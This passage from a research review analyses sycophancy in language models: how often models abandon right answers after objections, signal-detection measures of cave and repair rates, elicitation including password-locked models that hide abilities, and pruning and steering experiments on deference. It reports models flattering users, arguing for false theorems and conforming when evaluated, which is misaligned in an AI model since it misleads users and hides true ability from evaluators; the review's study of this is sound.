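If a lack of knowledge caused the caving, a model should cave most in the language it knows least. But Qwen caved more in English, its most accurate language, than in Japanese. In English, it got 73% of the MMLU questions right but gave up 63% of those right answers after an objection. In Japanese, it got 52% right and gave up 25% of them. The gap was wider on TruthfulQA, with cave rates of 64% in English and 10% in Japanese. More of Qwen's preference training may have been in English, but Pokharel and Agrawal did not test that. The pattern is also not a general rule, since they found a clear link between accuracy and caving in only one of the six combinations of model and question set.

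A single right answer is weak proof of competence, because the model may have guessed. Llama got 48% of the MMLU questions right in French and in Chinese. Suppose it knew the answers to a share *u* of the questions and picked one of four options at random for the rest. Then

*u* + (1 − *u*)/4 = 0.48

which gives *u* = 0.307. Llama would have guessed on the other 69.3% of questions and been right on a quarter of those, or 17.3% of the total. Lucky guesses would then make up 0.173/0.48, or about 36%, of its right answers.

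That is a lot of luck, but not enough to explain the caving. Llama gave up 61% of its right answers in each of these languages. Even if it dropped every lucky guess, it must also have dropped about 39% of the answers it knew. For Qwen in English, the same calculation gives at least 57%. (Luck would matter more if the models could often rule out an option before guessing.)

The names of the cells for wrong answers are more misleading. "Uninformed deference" includes every wrong answer that the model changed, and Pokharel and Agrawal acknowledge that 40–45% of these changes produced the right answer. A model that corrects its mistake after an objection has done what the user wanted. But random switching would succeed about as often, since it finds the right answer a third of the time with four options and half the time with three, as in their sample TruthfulQA question. "Honest uncertainty"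 is an even odder name, because it covers every case in which the model kept a wrong answer after the user objected.

Asking the neutral question more than once would filter out some lucky guesses. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps a question only if the model also answers it correctly when the options swap places. If Llama's guesses were independent, a second check like this would cut the share of its right answers that are lucky guesses from 36% to about 12%.

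Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, went further and asked each question 100 times, or 50 for the most expensive model. They measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answers,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

where *p*(*a*) is the share of runs in which the model chose option *a*. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. They then offered the model a new option, which was always wrong, and asked it to keep its answer or switch. On economics questions, the seven models switched 10% of the time on average if their answers had been perfectly consistent and 38% of the time if they had not. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7% and 77%.

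Guo and colleagues call switching from a consistent answer "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to preference training, but they tested only models that had already been through later training. They also did not separate right first answers from wrong ones, and a model can be consistently wrong. Switching under uncertainty may also come from training. Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts that preference training will increase deference most where the model was already unsure, so a trained habit could produce much of that 38%.

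A neutral prompt also doesn't show why a model gave in to an objection. The model may have learned to seek approval, or it may have treated the objection as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes the second case as a lapse in vigilance about what users say.

### Counting changes in both directions

Another test raises the same objection to right and wrong answers. A model that can use corrections, and has no strong tendency to give in or resist, should change most of its wrong answers and few of its right ones. A model that tends to give in will change many of both, and a stubborn one will change few of either. Counting only the right answers a model abandons would therefore give the stubborn model a high score.

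Lee counted both kinds of change and varied how long the model's reply to the objection could be. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 1,000 exam questions:

| | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Cave rate | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Repair rate | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 59% | 76% |

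The last row is the break-even accuracy *r*/(*r* + *k*), where *r* is the repair rate and *k* is the cave rate. An objection raises accuracy only if the model starts below this point. With short replies, the break-even point is 0.123/(0.123 + 0.084), or 59%. Qwen3-4B started above that, so the objection lowered its accuracy, although the loss was 1.3 points and could be chance. With long replies, the break-even point rose to 76%, and the same objection clearly raised accuracy.

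The cave rate alone would suggest that longer replies made the model worse. In Lee's other comparisons, the cave rate barely changed or rose slightly. On science questions, for example, Qwen3-4B's cave rate was 3.6% at both lengths, while its repair rate rose from 21% to 50%. Cutting replies short mainly hid repairs, but it also made some of the remaining answers unreliable. Even at the 1,024-token limit, Qwen3-4B gave up 39% of its right answers when its reply was cut off and 12% when it finished.

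Lee's design does not separate the effect of an objection from the effect of extra reasoning. Lee read the model's first answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D, before the model could write any reasoning. The second answer came after both an objection and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and Lee had no condition in which the model reasoned at that length without being challenged. Some of the corrected answers may therefore be due to the reasoning alone. They still show that the model was able to find the right answer, but to learn how it responds to correction, a tester should allow the same amount of reasoning before both answers.

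### Separating judgement from readiness to change

The cave and repair rates both depend on how well the model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones and on how readily it changes an answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two factors. In this theory, an observer gathers some amount of evidence and acts when that amount passes a threshold. Here the model gathers evidence that its first answer was wrong, and acting means changing that answer. The model will usually have more of this evidence when the answer really was wrong, but the amounts for right and wrong answers overlap, so any threshold produces some mistakes.

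Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A high *c* means that the model is reluctant to change. If *z* converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve, then

*d*′ = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*k*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*r*) + *z*(*k*)]

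*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same formulas for people who check AI-written text, with corrected errors as hits and altered true statements as false alarms. Applied to Qwen3-4B's rates, they give:

| Reply limit | *z*(*r*) | *z*(*k*) | Sensitivity *d*′ | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | −1.16 | −1.38 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 tokens | −0.17 | −1.10 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

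This illustrative calculation is not part of Lee's analysis. It suggests that room to reason made Qwen3-4B much better at identifying which answers to change and less biased against changing answers.

Some reluctance to change an answer is sensible when most first answers are right. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a checker should act only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to arise from an error as from a correct answer. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β is the odds that the answer was right, which for Qwen3-4B is 0.66/0.34, or about 1.9. The matching criterion is ln β/*d*′. With long replies this is 0.7, close to the model's actual 0.6, so its readiness to change was about right. With short replies it is 3, so the model should hardly ever have changed an answer, but it changed too readily given how poorly it could tell right answers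 from wrong ones.

Sensitivity corresponds to one of the abilities that correction requires, telling when a revision is wanted. The criterion is closer to a disposition. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single score cannot measure both. On a test of when to call a software tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, averaged over cases that needed the tool and cases that did not (65% and 64%). But the two models need opposite changes, because Gemma seldom called the tool even when it should have, and Phi called it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

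Dong and colleagues also changed the criterion alone. They steered four models' activations toward acting, then trained each original model to imitate its steered copy. The trained models were more inclined to act, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct answers instead raised sensitivity but also shifted the criterion. These experiments tested decisions such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room, not responses to correction. However, Lee found something similar with objections, where steering that stopped Qwen3-4B from caving also eliminated nearly all its repairs.

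On multiple-choice questions, a repair requires the model both to notice the error and to find the right option, so a model that notices the error but picks another wrong option gets no credit. For the same reason, a model that switches at random scores below zero. If it switched on 30% of four-option questions, it would give up 30% of its right answers and correct only 10% of its wrong ones, for a *d*′ of about −0.8. In small samples, a rate can be 0% or 100%, which makes *z* infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count. Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion estimated from right-or-wrong labels depends on the mix of examples, so comparing criteria between easy and hard questions would be unwise.

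### Reversing the request

A tester can also keep the claim fixed and ask the model to argue the other side. If the model defends a false statement because it believes the statement, it should object when a user asks for a refutation. If the model is following the user, it will argue for whichever side the user requests.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to produce 501 false but plausible statements, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 offered a proof of the false statement 28.5% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B did so 55.5% of the time. To check whether Qwen3-4B sincerely accepted these statements, they asked it to prove the opposite of each one. It tried to do so in 97.7% of cases, and they traced the rest to misunderstandings of the problem. They conclude that the request, rather than the model's own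 view, determined which side it argued.

Petrov and colleagues state that the model "correctly disproves" the statements in the vast majority of cases, but the experiment they describe counted only attempts. A model with no idea whether a statement is true could try to prove it in one trial and disprove it in another. Qwen3-4B solved only 34% of the original problems, so many of its disproofs probably failed too. The reversal is good evidence that the model follows the user's framing, but weak evidence that it could have spotted the error. A better test would ask the model neutrally whether the statement is true and grade its proof.

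The comparison by difficulty helps more on that point. On problems requiring a full proof, GPT-5 defended the false version 21% of the time if it had solved the original problem and 47% of the time if it had not. A model that solves the original may still be unable to recognise that the altered version is false. Still, the difference suggests that lack of ability causes a large part of the failure, though the 21% is harder to explain that way.

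Reversing a question can also show whether a model prefers a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise, then whether it was a mistake, so that "No" meant opposite things. Most of the models were reluctant to use the tool under both wordings, but in four, nearly all the apparent reluctance was a preference for answering "No". A tester who only asks a model "Is this table wrong?" could likewise mistake a preference for "No" for a judgement that the table is right.

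### Trying to bring the ability out

Elicitation keeps the task and the correction the same but changes the help the model gets. By Barnes's test, help that adds no information about the task can only bring out an ability the model already had. Some of the strongest evidence comes from simple instructions. When Pokharel and Agrawal told Qwen to write two or three sentences of reasoning in English before its final answer, its cave rate on MMLU fell from 42% to 8%. The same instruction cut GPT-5.4 mini's cave rate on TruthfulQA from 21% to 3% but did not improve its accuracy under a neutral prompt (77% without the instruction and 76% with it). GPT-5.4 mini could therefore already produce the answers it had been abandoning. Its MMLU result is less clear because the instruction also raised its neutral accuracy from 80% to 88%, and may therefore have improved its competence.

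Telling a model to stand its ground is less dependable. An instruction not to change an answer just because someone disagrees helped Qwen and GPT-5.4 mini but made little difference to Llama. Lee gave Qwen3-4B a similar instruction, with short replies, and saw no measurable effect. An instruction succeeds only if it lowers the cave rate without also lowering the repair rate, because a model that rejected every correction would have a low cave rate too.

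A tester can also change how the correction is delivered. Using logic puzzles, *In-Place Feedback* (2025) compared sending a model feedback in a new message with editing the feedback into the model's own answer, so that the model continued from the corrected text. Models made better use of the edits and were more likely to work out what else had to change. This suggests that their earlier reasoning had been making the correction harder to apply. Editing the answer is not quite the same test as sending a message, though, because the person making the edit has already done part of the correction.

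If prompts fail, a little training may work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, studied small models trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems in one attempt. When such a model failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases. Models of several sizes gave fewer different answers after this training than before it, so the training had apparently strengthened a habit of repeating answers. The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on conversations where the only feedback was a phrase such as "Let's try again". Success over several attempts improved by up to 14%, with no loss in single attempts.

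"Try again" contains no mathematics, which supports the view that the model already had the ability. But during this training the phrase only ever followed a wrong answer, so the model could earn rewards by changing its answer whenever it saw the phrase. The training might therefore have made the model more willing to change its answers without making it better at judging which ones were wrong. Testing it with objections to correct answers would show whether its judgement had improved.

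In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained a "student" model on competition maths problems, with guidance from a "teacher" model that had access to the solution. They rewarded the student if it eventually solved the problem. The student then made better use of feedback on coding problems, and training on code helped with maths in the same way. The maths dialogues could hardly have taught it to program, so it must have already had the coding knowledge it needed. The training may still have taught it how to use feedback.

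If a model succeeds at a task after very little training, that is good evidence that it already had the ability. *Bits That Count* measures how much useful information a model takes in from its training examples, and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. Sometimes a few bits from a single example are enough. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on just 29 worked examples brought out strong reasoning in a model with 32 billion parameters but gave small or negative gains in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion, which suggests that so little training cannot create an ability the model lacks.

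Failing a task is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than succeeding is that it has one, as experiments with deliberately hidden abilities show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored full performance without the password, but training could be unreliable when no good demonstrations were available. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting brought out hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions where steering did not, so a tester who had tried only steering would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked those abilities.

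Tests of ordinary models can mislead in the same way. Petrov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples of spotting false theorems, and the share of false statements it tried to prove fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%. Telling the original model to check the problem first lowered the share to 43.7%, and having it repeatedly verify its own work, with a warning about false statements, lowered it to 32.1%. The training result on its own would have made the model look less able than it was. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, so there is no obvious point at which to stop looking.

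### Testing the delivery table

To apply these tests to the delivery table, a tester could write 200 conversations that all include the manager's request for arrival order and the objection "No, that's the wrong date." In half of them, the model's first table is sorted by order date and the manager is right. In the other half, the table is correct and the manager has read the wrong column. The tester also makes the original request in fresh chats with no objection. Suppose that three models sort the list correctly in 95% of those chats, so all of them can do the sorting, but respond to the objection like this:

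| Model | Mends a wrong table | Spoils a right table | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| C | 95% | 60% | 1.4 | −0.9 |

B can tell quite well when the manager is right but is too reluctant to act on it. To a tester who looked only at wrong tables, this would seem to be the same fault as A's. C can also tell when the manager is right, but gives way too easily. To find out whether C does so to please the manager or because it trusts complaints too much, the tester would have to change who appears to be complaining.

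A's changes barely depend on whether the table is wrong. The tester could show it a wrongly sorted table and ask it to explain why the order is right, then in another chat ask why the same order is wrong. If A obliges both times, it is following the request, but the tester still won't know whether it can see the error. It would be more informative to ask A which date the table is sorted by. If A answers correctly, it can read the table well enough to check the complaint.

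The next step is to add an instruction to the manager's message: "Before you reply, write down which date I asked for and which date the table uses." This gives A no new information. If A now fixes 90% of the wrong tables and spoils only 5% of the right ones, it could already use the correction but was failing to check, so the failure is dispositional. If the instruction doesn't help but "sort by the day the goods reached us" does, A could sort the table but probably could not interpret the original complaint. If A still fails after the manager repeats the whole request, the tester allows a longer reply, and A gets brief training on other corrections, then inability is the best explanation, at least until someone finds a prompt that works.

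## Whether giving in to a user is people-pleasing or misjudged evidence

Model C in the delivery test could usually tell when the manager was right, but it still spoiled 60% of the correct tables after a complaint. This may have been people-pleasing, or the model may have treated the complaint as strong evidence that the table was wrong.

These explanations differ on whether the mistake is in the model's estimate or in how it acts on that estimate. Suppose C is 95% sure that its table is right, which is odds of 19 to 1. If managers are nine times as likely to complain about a wrong table as about a right one, the complaint should cut the odds to 19 to 9, or 68%, and C should keep the table. A people-pleasing model could arrive at 68% and still hand over what the manager seems to want. A model that misjudges evidence might treat a complaint as fifty times as likely when the table is wrong.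 Its odds would fall to 19 to 50, or about 28%, so re-sorting the table would look sensible, and the manager would get the same spoiled table as from the people-pleasing model.

Itai Shapira, Myra Cheng and Hadas Orgad defend the second explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, from October 2026. In-context updating means changing an answer because of information supplied during the conversation, as a model should when a search turns up a newer fact. They argue that a model that gives way on a factual question is updating in this way but giving too much weight to the user's word. They accept that preference training rewards agreement and offer their account as a refinement of that view. Shapira also led the work on how RLHF amplifies sycophancy.

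### The same claim from different speakers

They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They varied whether this claim came from the user, someone the user had asked, a professor, a textbook, several sources in agreement, or a lookup tool that the model called itself.

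How strong the evidence seemed affected the models' answers more than the channel it came through. Models changed some answers in response to every kind of speaker, but far more in response to credible sources than to the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user reported that a tool had returned an answer, most models followed it nearly as often as when the tool returned it directly.

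In another test, a source such as a professor backed one wrong option and the user backed a different one. When models changed their answers, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. The team also swapped which speaker backed which option, so the appeal of a particular option cannot explain this result. If people-pleasing were the main reason for the changes, the models should have sided with the user.

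However, models followed an unsupported claim more often when it was the user's own than when the user passed it on from a friend. *BASIL* (2025), which compares models' stated probabilities with Bayes's rule, also found that a user's belief influenced models more than a third party's did. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found more deference to claims in the first person than in the third, while the speaker's stated expertise made little difference. Someone weighing evidence would normally consider the speaker's expertise rather than the grammatical person of the claim.

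One result from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's own tests on two small open models is harder for the evidence account to explain. In one set of prompts, the user only hoped for a particular answer, without claiming to know it, as in "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. Such a wish is not evidence that the option is right, yet Llama-3.1-8B gave up its right answer 58% of the time, about as often as when the user stated a belief or a doubt (57%). Qwen2.5-7B did so 74% of the time, compared with 51% for beliefs and doubts. The models may have read some of these wishes as instructions and been obeying the user rather than flattering them, but overrated evidence is an unlikely explanation in either case. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used these prompts to check how widely another result held and did not discuss this problem.

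### Who sees the answer

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested whether it matters that the user reads the reply. They told the four frontier models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. Either way, they told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

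This would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the team tested whether they understood who would see the reply and could act on that knowledge. It asked the models who would receive the reply. It also had them choose between RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the reply, and SAFE, which earned a fixed number of points either way.

The result is good evidence against the idea that the model calculates when flattery will be rewarded, but weaker evidence against a habit of pleasing people. A model trained on millions of replies that users did see may have learned to agree without learning to check whether a user will see its reply. Telling the model that only correctness counts may also have reduced any difference between the two conditions.

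Audience matters in some settings. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) used a 1955 distinction by the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard between following a group because you think it knows better (informational influence) and following it because you want its acceptance (normative influence). In the experiment, each model took part in a 20-person vote on whether to display an apple or a banana. In the prompt, the researchers gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several colleagues preferred the other.

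Four of six models went along with their colleagues more often when the vote was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote, but conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Since no fruit is the correct answer, switching could not make these models less accurate, whereas in the private-grader test it could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The models may also have been playing the part of an office worker, which the prompt more or less encouraged.

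Bito et al. then compared how the activations of Llama-3.1-70B shifted when the prompt made the vote public and when it made the colleagues better informed. In the early layers, the two shifts pointed in different directions. This is some evidence against the claim in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) that deference to a user and conformity to a group share one sensitivity to social and emotional signals.

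Personal stories can also sway a model. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four small reasoning models on science questions that they usually answered correctly under a neutral prompt. A wrong suggestion alone did not reliably mislead them, so Duszenko preceded it with a longer conversation in which the user shared worries or personal stakes. In one, the user said a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the typical events at plate boundaries. The model's reasoning favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until it mentioned the village and switched to the user's answer.

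Even this example is ambiguous, because tsunamis are related to plate boundaries. Duszenko had Claude Opus 4.5 sort 1,462 reasoning sentences that had moved one model toward the user's answer. In only 6% of them did the model put supporting the user ahead of being correct. In 22% it treated the user's suggestion as a constraint to satisfy, and in 41% it made up a plausible but false argument for the suggestion. Written reasoning doesn't always show why a model gave its answer, so the 6% figure does not rule out people-pleasing.

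### Less deferential or just harder to move

A model may defer less to users because it judges their claims better, or because it seldom changes its answer for anyone. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared how often models adopted an answer when it came from the user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy. In half of the questions, the model first gave a wrong answer and the user or source endorsed the right one.

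| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far better on the first measure. But it moved only six points more for a credible source than for an unsupported user, while Sonnet 5 moved 20 points more. On these figures, Opus 5 is harder to move but shows no sign of being better at telling good evidence from bad. It may simply have been more confident in its first answers.

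Interventions on a single model avoid that problem. The team tried system messages that warned the model against deferring to users but did not mention other sources. These messages reduced how often it deferred to users and also how often it followed credible sources, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models. Similarly, Lee found that steering Qwen3-4B against caving removed most of its repairs.

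*BASIL* gives another reason to measure both. In models that underreact to evidence, deference can move a stated probability closer to what Bayes's rule requires, but for the wrong reason. Removing the deference would then move the probability further from it.

### Cutting out the weights behind deference

A correlation in behaviour does not show that the two kinds of updating use the same parts of the network. To test that, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad changed the parameters, or weights, of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 cases per model in which it had given way to a user, then estimated how much less likely those replies would become if one weight *w* were set to zero. The estimate is

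Δ ≈ −*w* · ∂ℓ/∂*w*

where ℓ is the loss, a number that is high when the model finds a reply unlikely. A large positive Δ marks a weight that helps the model give way. They then excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero, about one in ten million.

On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, Llama's rate of giving way fell from 57% to 38% and Qwen's from 51% to 29%. Zeroing 1,000 randomly chosen similar weights had almost no effect. Scores on general tests mostly changed by no more than a few points, and the models could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

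The pruned models also became less responsive to reliable sources, although the team had used no examples of such sources to choose the weights. The table shows how far a claim moved each model toward the asserted answer, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

| Claim | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
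| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of a reliable source's correction by 53%, more than the 35% reduction for a user's wrong claim. In Qwen, it reduced the influence of the user's claim more, by 42% compared with 25% for the correction. Even after pruning, a user's unsupported claim multiplied Llama's odds of giving the wrong answer by about 38, down from about 270.

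The manager's "No, that's the wrong date" casts doubt on an answer without supplying another. For such messages, the drop in Llama was smaller, at 11–17% in log-odds, and the drop in Qwen was 34–41%. The link between deference and useful updating is therefore clearest, at least in Llama, for messages that name an answer.

Finally, the team selected weights from scratch using only claims from reliable sources, and found that the models handle these claims partly with the same weights they use to defer to users. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the set chosen for deference to users. A set chosen for factual recall shared only about 1% of its weights with the deference set. Repeating the selection for deference with different examples reproduced 85% of the original weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so the overlap with reliable sources was a little under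 half of what the method could be expected to find.

### Removing a direction

In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (September 2026), Kumar and Chopra seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked models trivia questions and attributed the same wrong answer either to a source ("According to the verified source, the answer is") or to the user ("I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is"). The source misled most of the models more often than the user did, which agrees with Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's results. Kumar and Chopra then tried to switch off each kind of deference separately.

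Their method, projection removal, works on the activations, the long list of numbers that a model computes at each layer:

1. Record the activations for many questions with the source's claim added, and average them. Do the same for the questions alone.
2. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the "source direction", the way the source's claim typically shifts the activations. Scale it to a length of one.
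3. When the model reads a new prompt, measure how far its activations extend along that direction.
4. Subtract that amount and let the model continue from what is left.

If *h* is the list of activations and *v* the direction, full removal gives

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

With only two numbers, an activation of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The part along the direction has gone and the rest is untouched. Kumar and Chopra built a "user direction" in the same way from the user's claims. The table gives the change in how often models followed the wrong answer, in percentage points:

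| Model | Direction removed | Following a source | Following a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user direction mainly affected agreement with users, and removing the source direction mainly affected deference to sources. The separation was less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources just as much, so Kumar and Chopra draw no conclusion from that model.

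They also used the contrast between source and user to build a separate direction, after removing what the two had in common. Shifting the activations from "source" toward "user", without changing the prompt, closed 55–61% of the gap in compliance between the two speakers. The models therefore represent who made a claim, and this representation affects whether they accept it.

### Whether the two results conflict

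The source and user directions are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90–0.99, where 1 means identical. At 0.95, removing the source direction would also remove most of the typical shift caused by a user's claim, leaving about 31% of its length. Yet in Qwen3.5, removing the source direction lowered compliance with users by only 17 points, while removing the user direction lowered it by 42. The small part that differs between the two directions must therefore matter a great deal.

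Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions share a large component, which represents that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a smaller component depends on the speaker. They did not isolate the shared component, but another of their experiments supports this explanation. They added a direction learned from trivia with source endorsements during conversations in which a user kept pressing a false belief. GPT-OSS then gave in to the user in 91% of conversations instead of 39%, and Qwen3.5 in 63% instead of 45%. The effects in the other models were too small to distinguish from chance.

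The pruning experiment found something close to this, a partial overlap in the weights. A model that weighs evidence properly also has to track who is speaking, so that it can give a textbook more weight than a stranger. Separate signals for users and sources are therefore compatible with the in-context updating account, and do not show that deference to users is people-pleasing.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad warn that making a model less deferential to users may also make it ignore good sources, while Kumar and Chopra warn that it may still believe bad ones. Both can happen, depending on the method, because a general instruction or a change to the weights may have broader effects than removing one direction. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether their altered models still accepted correct information from a source, so they have not shown that the trade-off can be avoided.

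Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering results seem to show that false agreement can be changed with little effect on true agreement or praise. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 points on average across the layers, while the largest side effect on true agreement or praise averaged 1.0. But those figures come from questions the model could already answer, and agreeing with a user who is right about such a question requires no change of mind. On harder, unfiltered questions, steering was still selective, though its effects were weaker. The pruning experiment separately tested whether a model that starts out wrong accepts a correction, and pruning impaired this.

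Their distinction between agreement and praise is better supported. Pruning the weights behind factual deference did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or validation of their feelings. So a single drive to please probably doesn't explain all of these behaviours, although rewards for pleasing people could have produced each of them separately.

How separate such behaviours are may also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, could recognise giving way on opinions after being trained to recognise giving way on facts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the probe scored 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B and only 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering experiments also pointed to largely shared directions in Gemma and distinct ones in Llama.

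### The right answer inside a model that gives way

Several studies have found that a model can give in to a user even when it can identify the right answer. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) tested two models in conversations where the user assumed something false. When asked separately to choose between the false statement and the true one, the models chose the true one more than 95% of the time. This held even for conversations in which they had given in immediately, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain those failures.

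Other models are less certain of their answers. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave inconsistent answers to about 10% of economics questions but nearly half of business questions. When a model's answers are that uncertain, it is reasonable for it to give the user's opinion some weight.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked inside twelve open models. Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. Pandey ranked them by how strongly they reacted to the difference between true and false statements, and separately by how strongly they reacted to the difference between mistaken and correct users. In the median model, 67% of the top heads were on both lists. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% before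 and 70% after). These heads evidently help the model resist a mistaken user, and its factual judgement survives without them. (The same check on Qwen3-8B is uninformative, because it scored 50% both times, which is what guessing would give on true-or-false questions.)

Pandey concludes that a model that gives way "registers the user is wrong, and agrees anyway". But the misjudged-evidence account also predicts that the right answer will remain inside the model. A traveler who remembers that a train leaves at 9:10 can believe a clerk who says 9:40 and still remember the earlier time. Pandey uses "lying" to mean an internal signal that separates true assertions from false ones, and makes no claim about intent.

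A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Silencing heads, pruning weights or removing a direction provides stronger evidence, because a change in behaviour shows that the altered part contributed to it. None of these methods identifies a motive, since a wish to please and an exaggerated trust in users would both depend on some set of weights, and the experiments would locate those weights in either case.

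Pandey's comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B better separates ability from disposition. Meta built both on the same pretrained model and changed only the later training. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the number of shared attention heads among the top 72 fell from 57 to 51. The older model already had most of the mechanism for noticing users' errors, so much of its deference was probably a tendency that further training could change.

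### What kind of failure it is

People-pleasing and misjudged evidence can both explain why the same model gives in. If raters prefer replies that agree with the user, preference training can teach a model to overrate what users say. In the delivery example, training would have raised the weight the model gives a complaint from nine to fifty. The raters' preference for agreement would be the cause, even though the model was not trying to please anyone.

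A model that gives in without wishing to please the user does not necessarily lack an ability. If it could weigh the manager's complaint correctly when prompted well, but normally gives it too much weight, its failure is still dispositional. If no prompt or brief training enables it to tell sound complaints from unsound ones, it lacks an ability that correction requires, which is telling when a revision is needed.

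The evidence suggests that models give in partly to please users and partly because they misjudge evidence. Frontier models trust a source more when it has a better record, so they can at least partly judge reliability. But ranking sources is easier than giving each the right weight, and in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 12B changed answers on the advice of an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss. The system messages against deference made models less willing to change their answers for anyone, without improving their judgement. Models may find it easier to discount a user's wishes than a user's claims. One such message cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving way to wishes from 58% to 4%, and to beliefs and doubts from 57% to 22%, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 57% to 36%.

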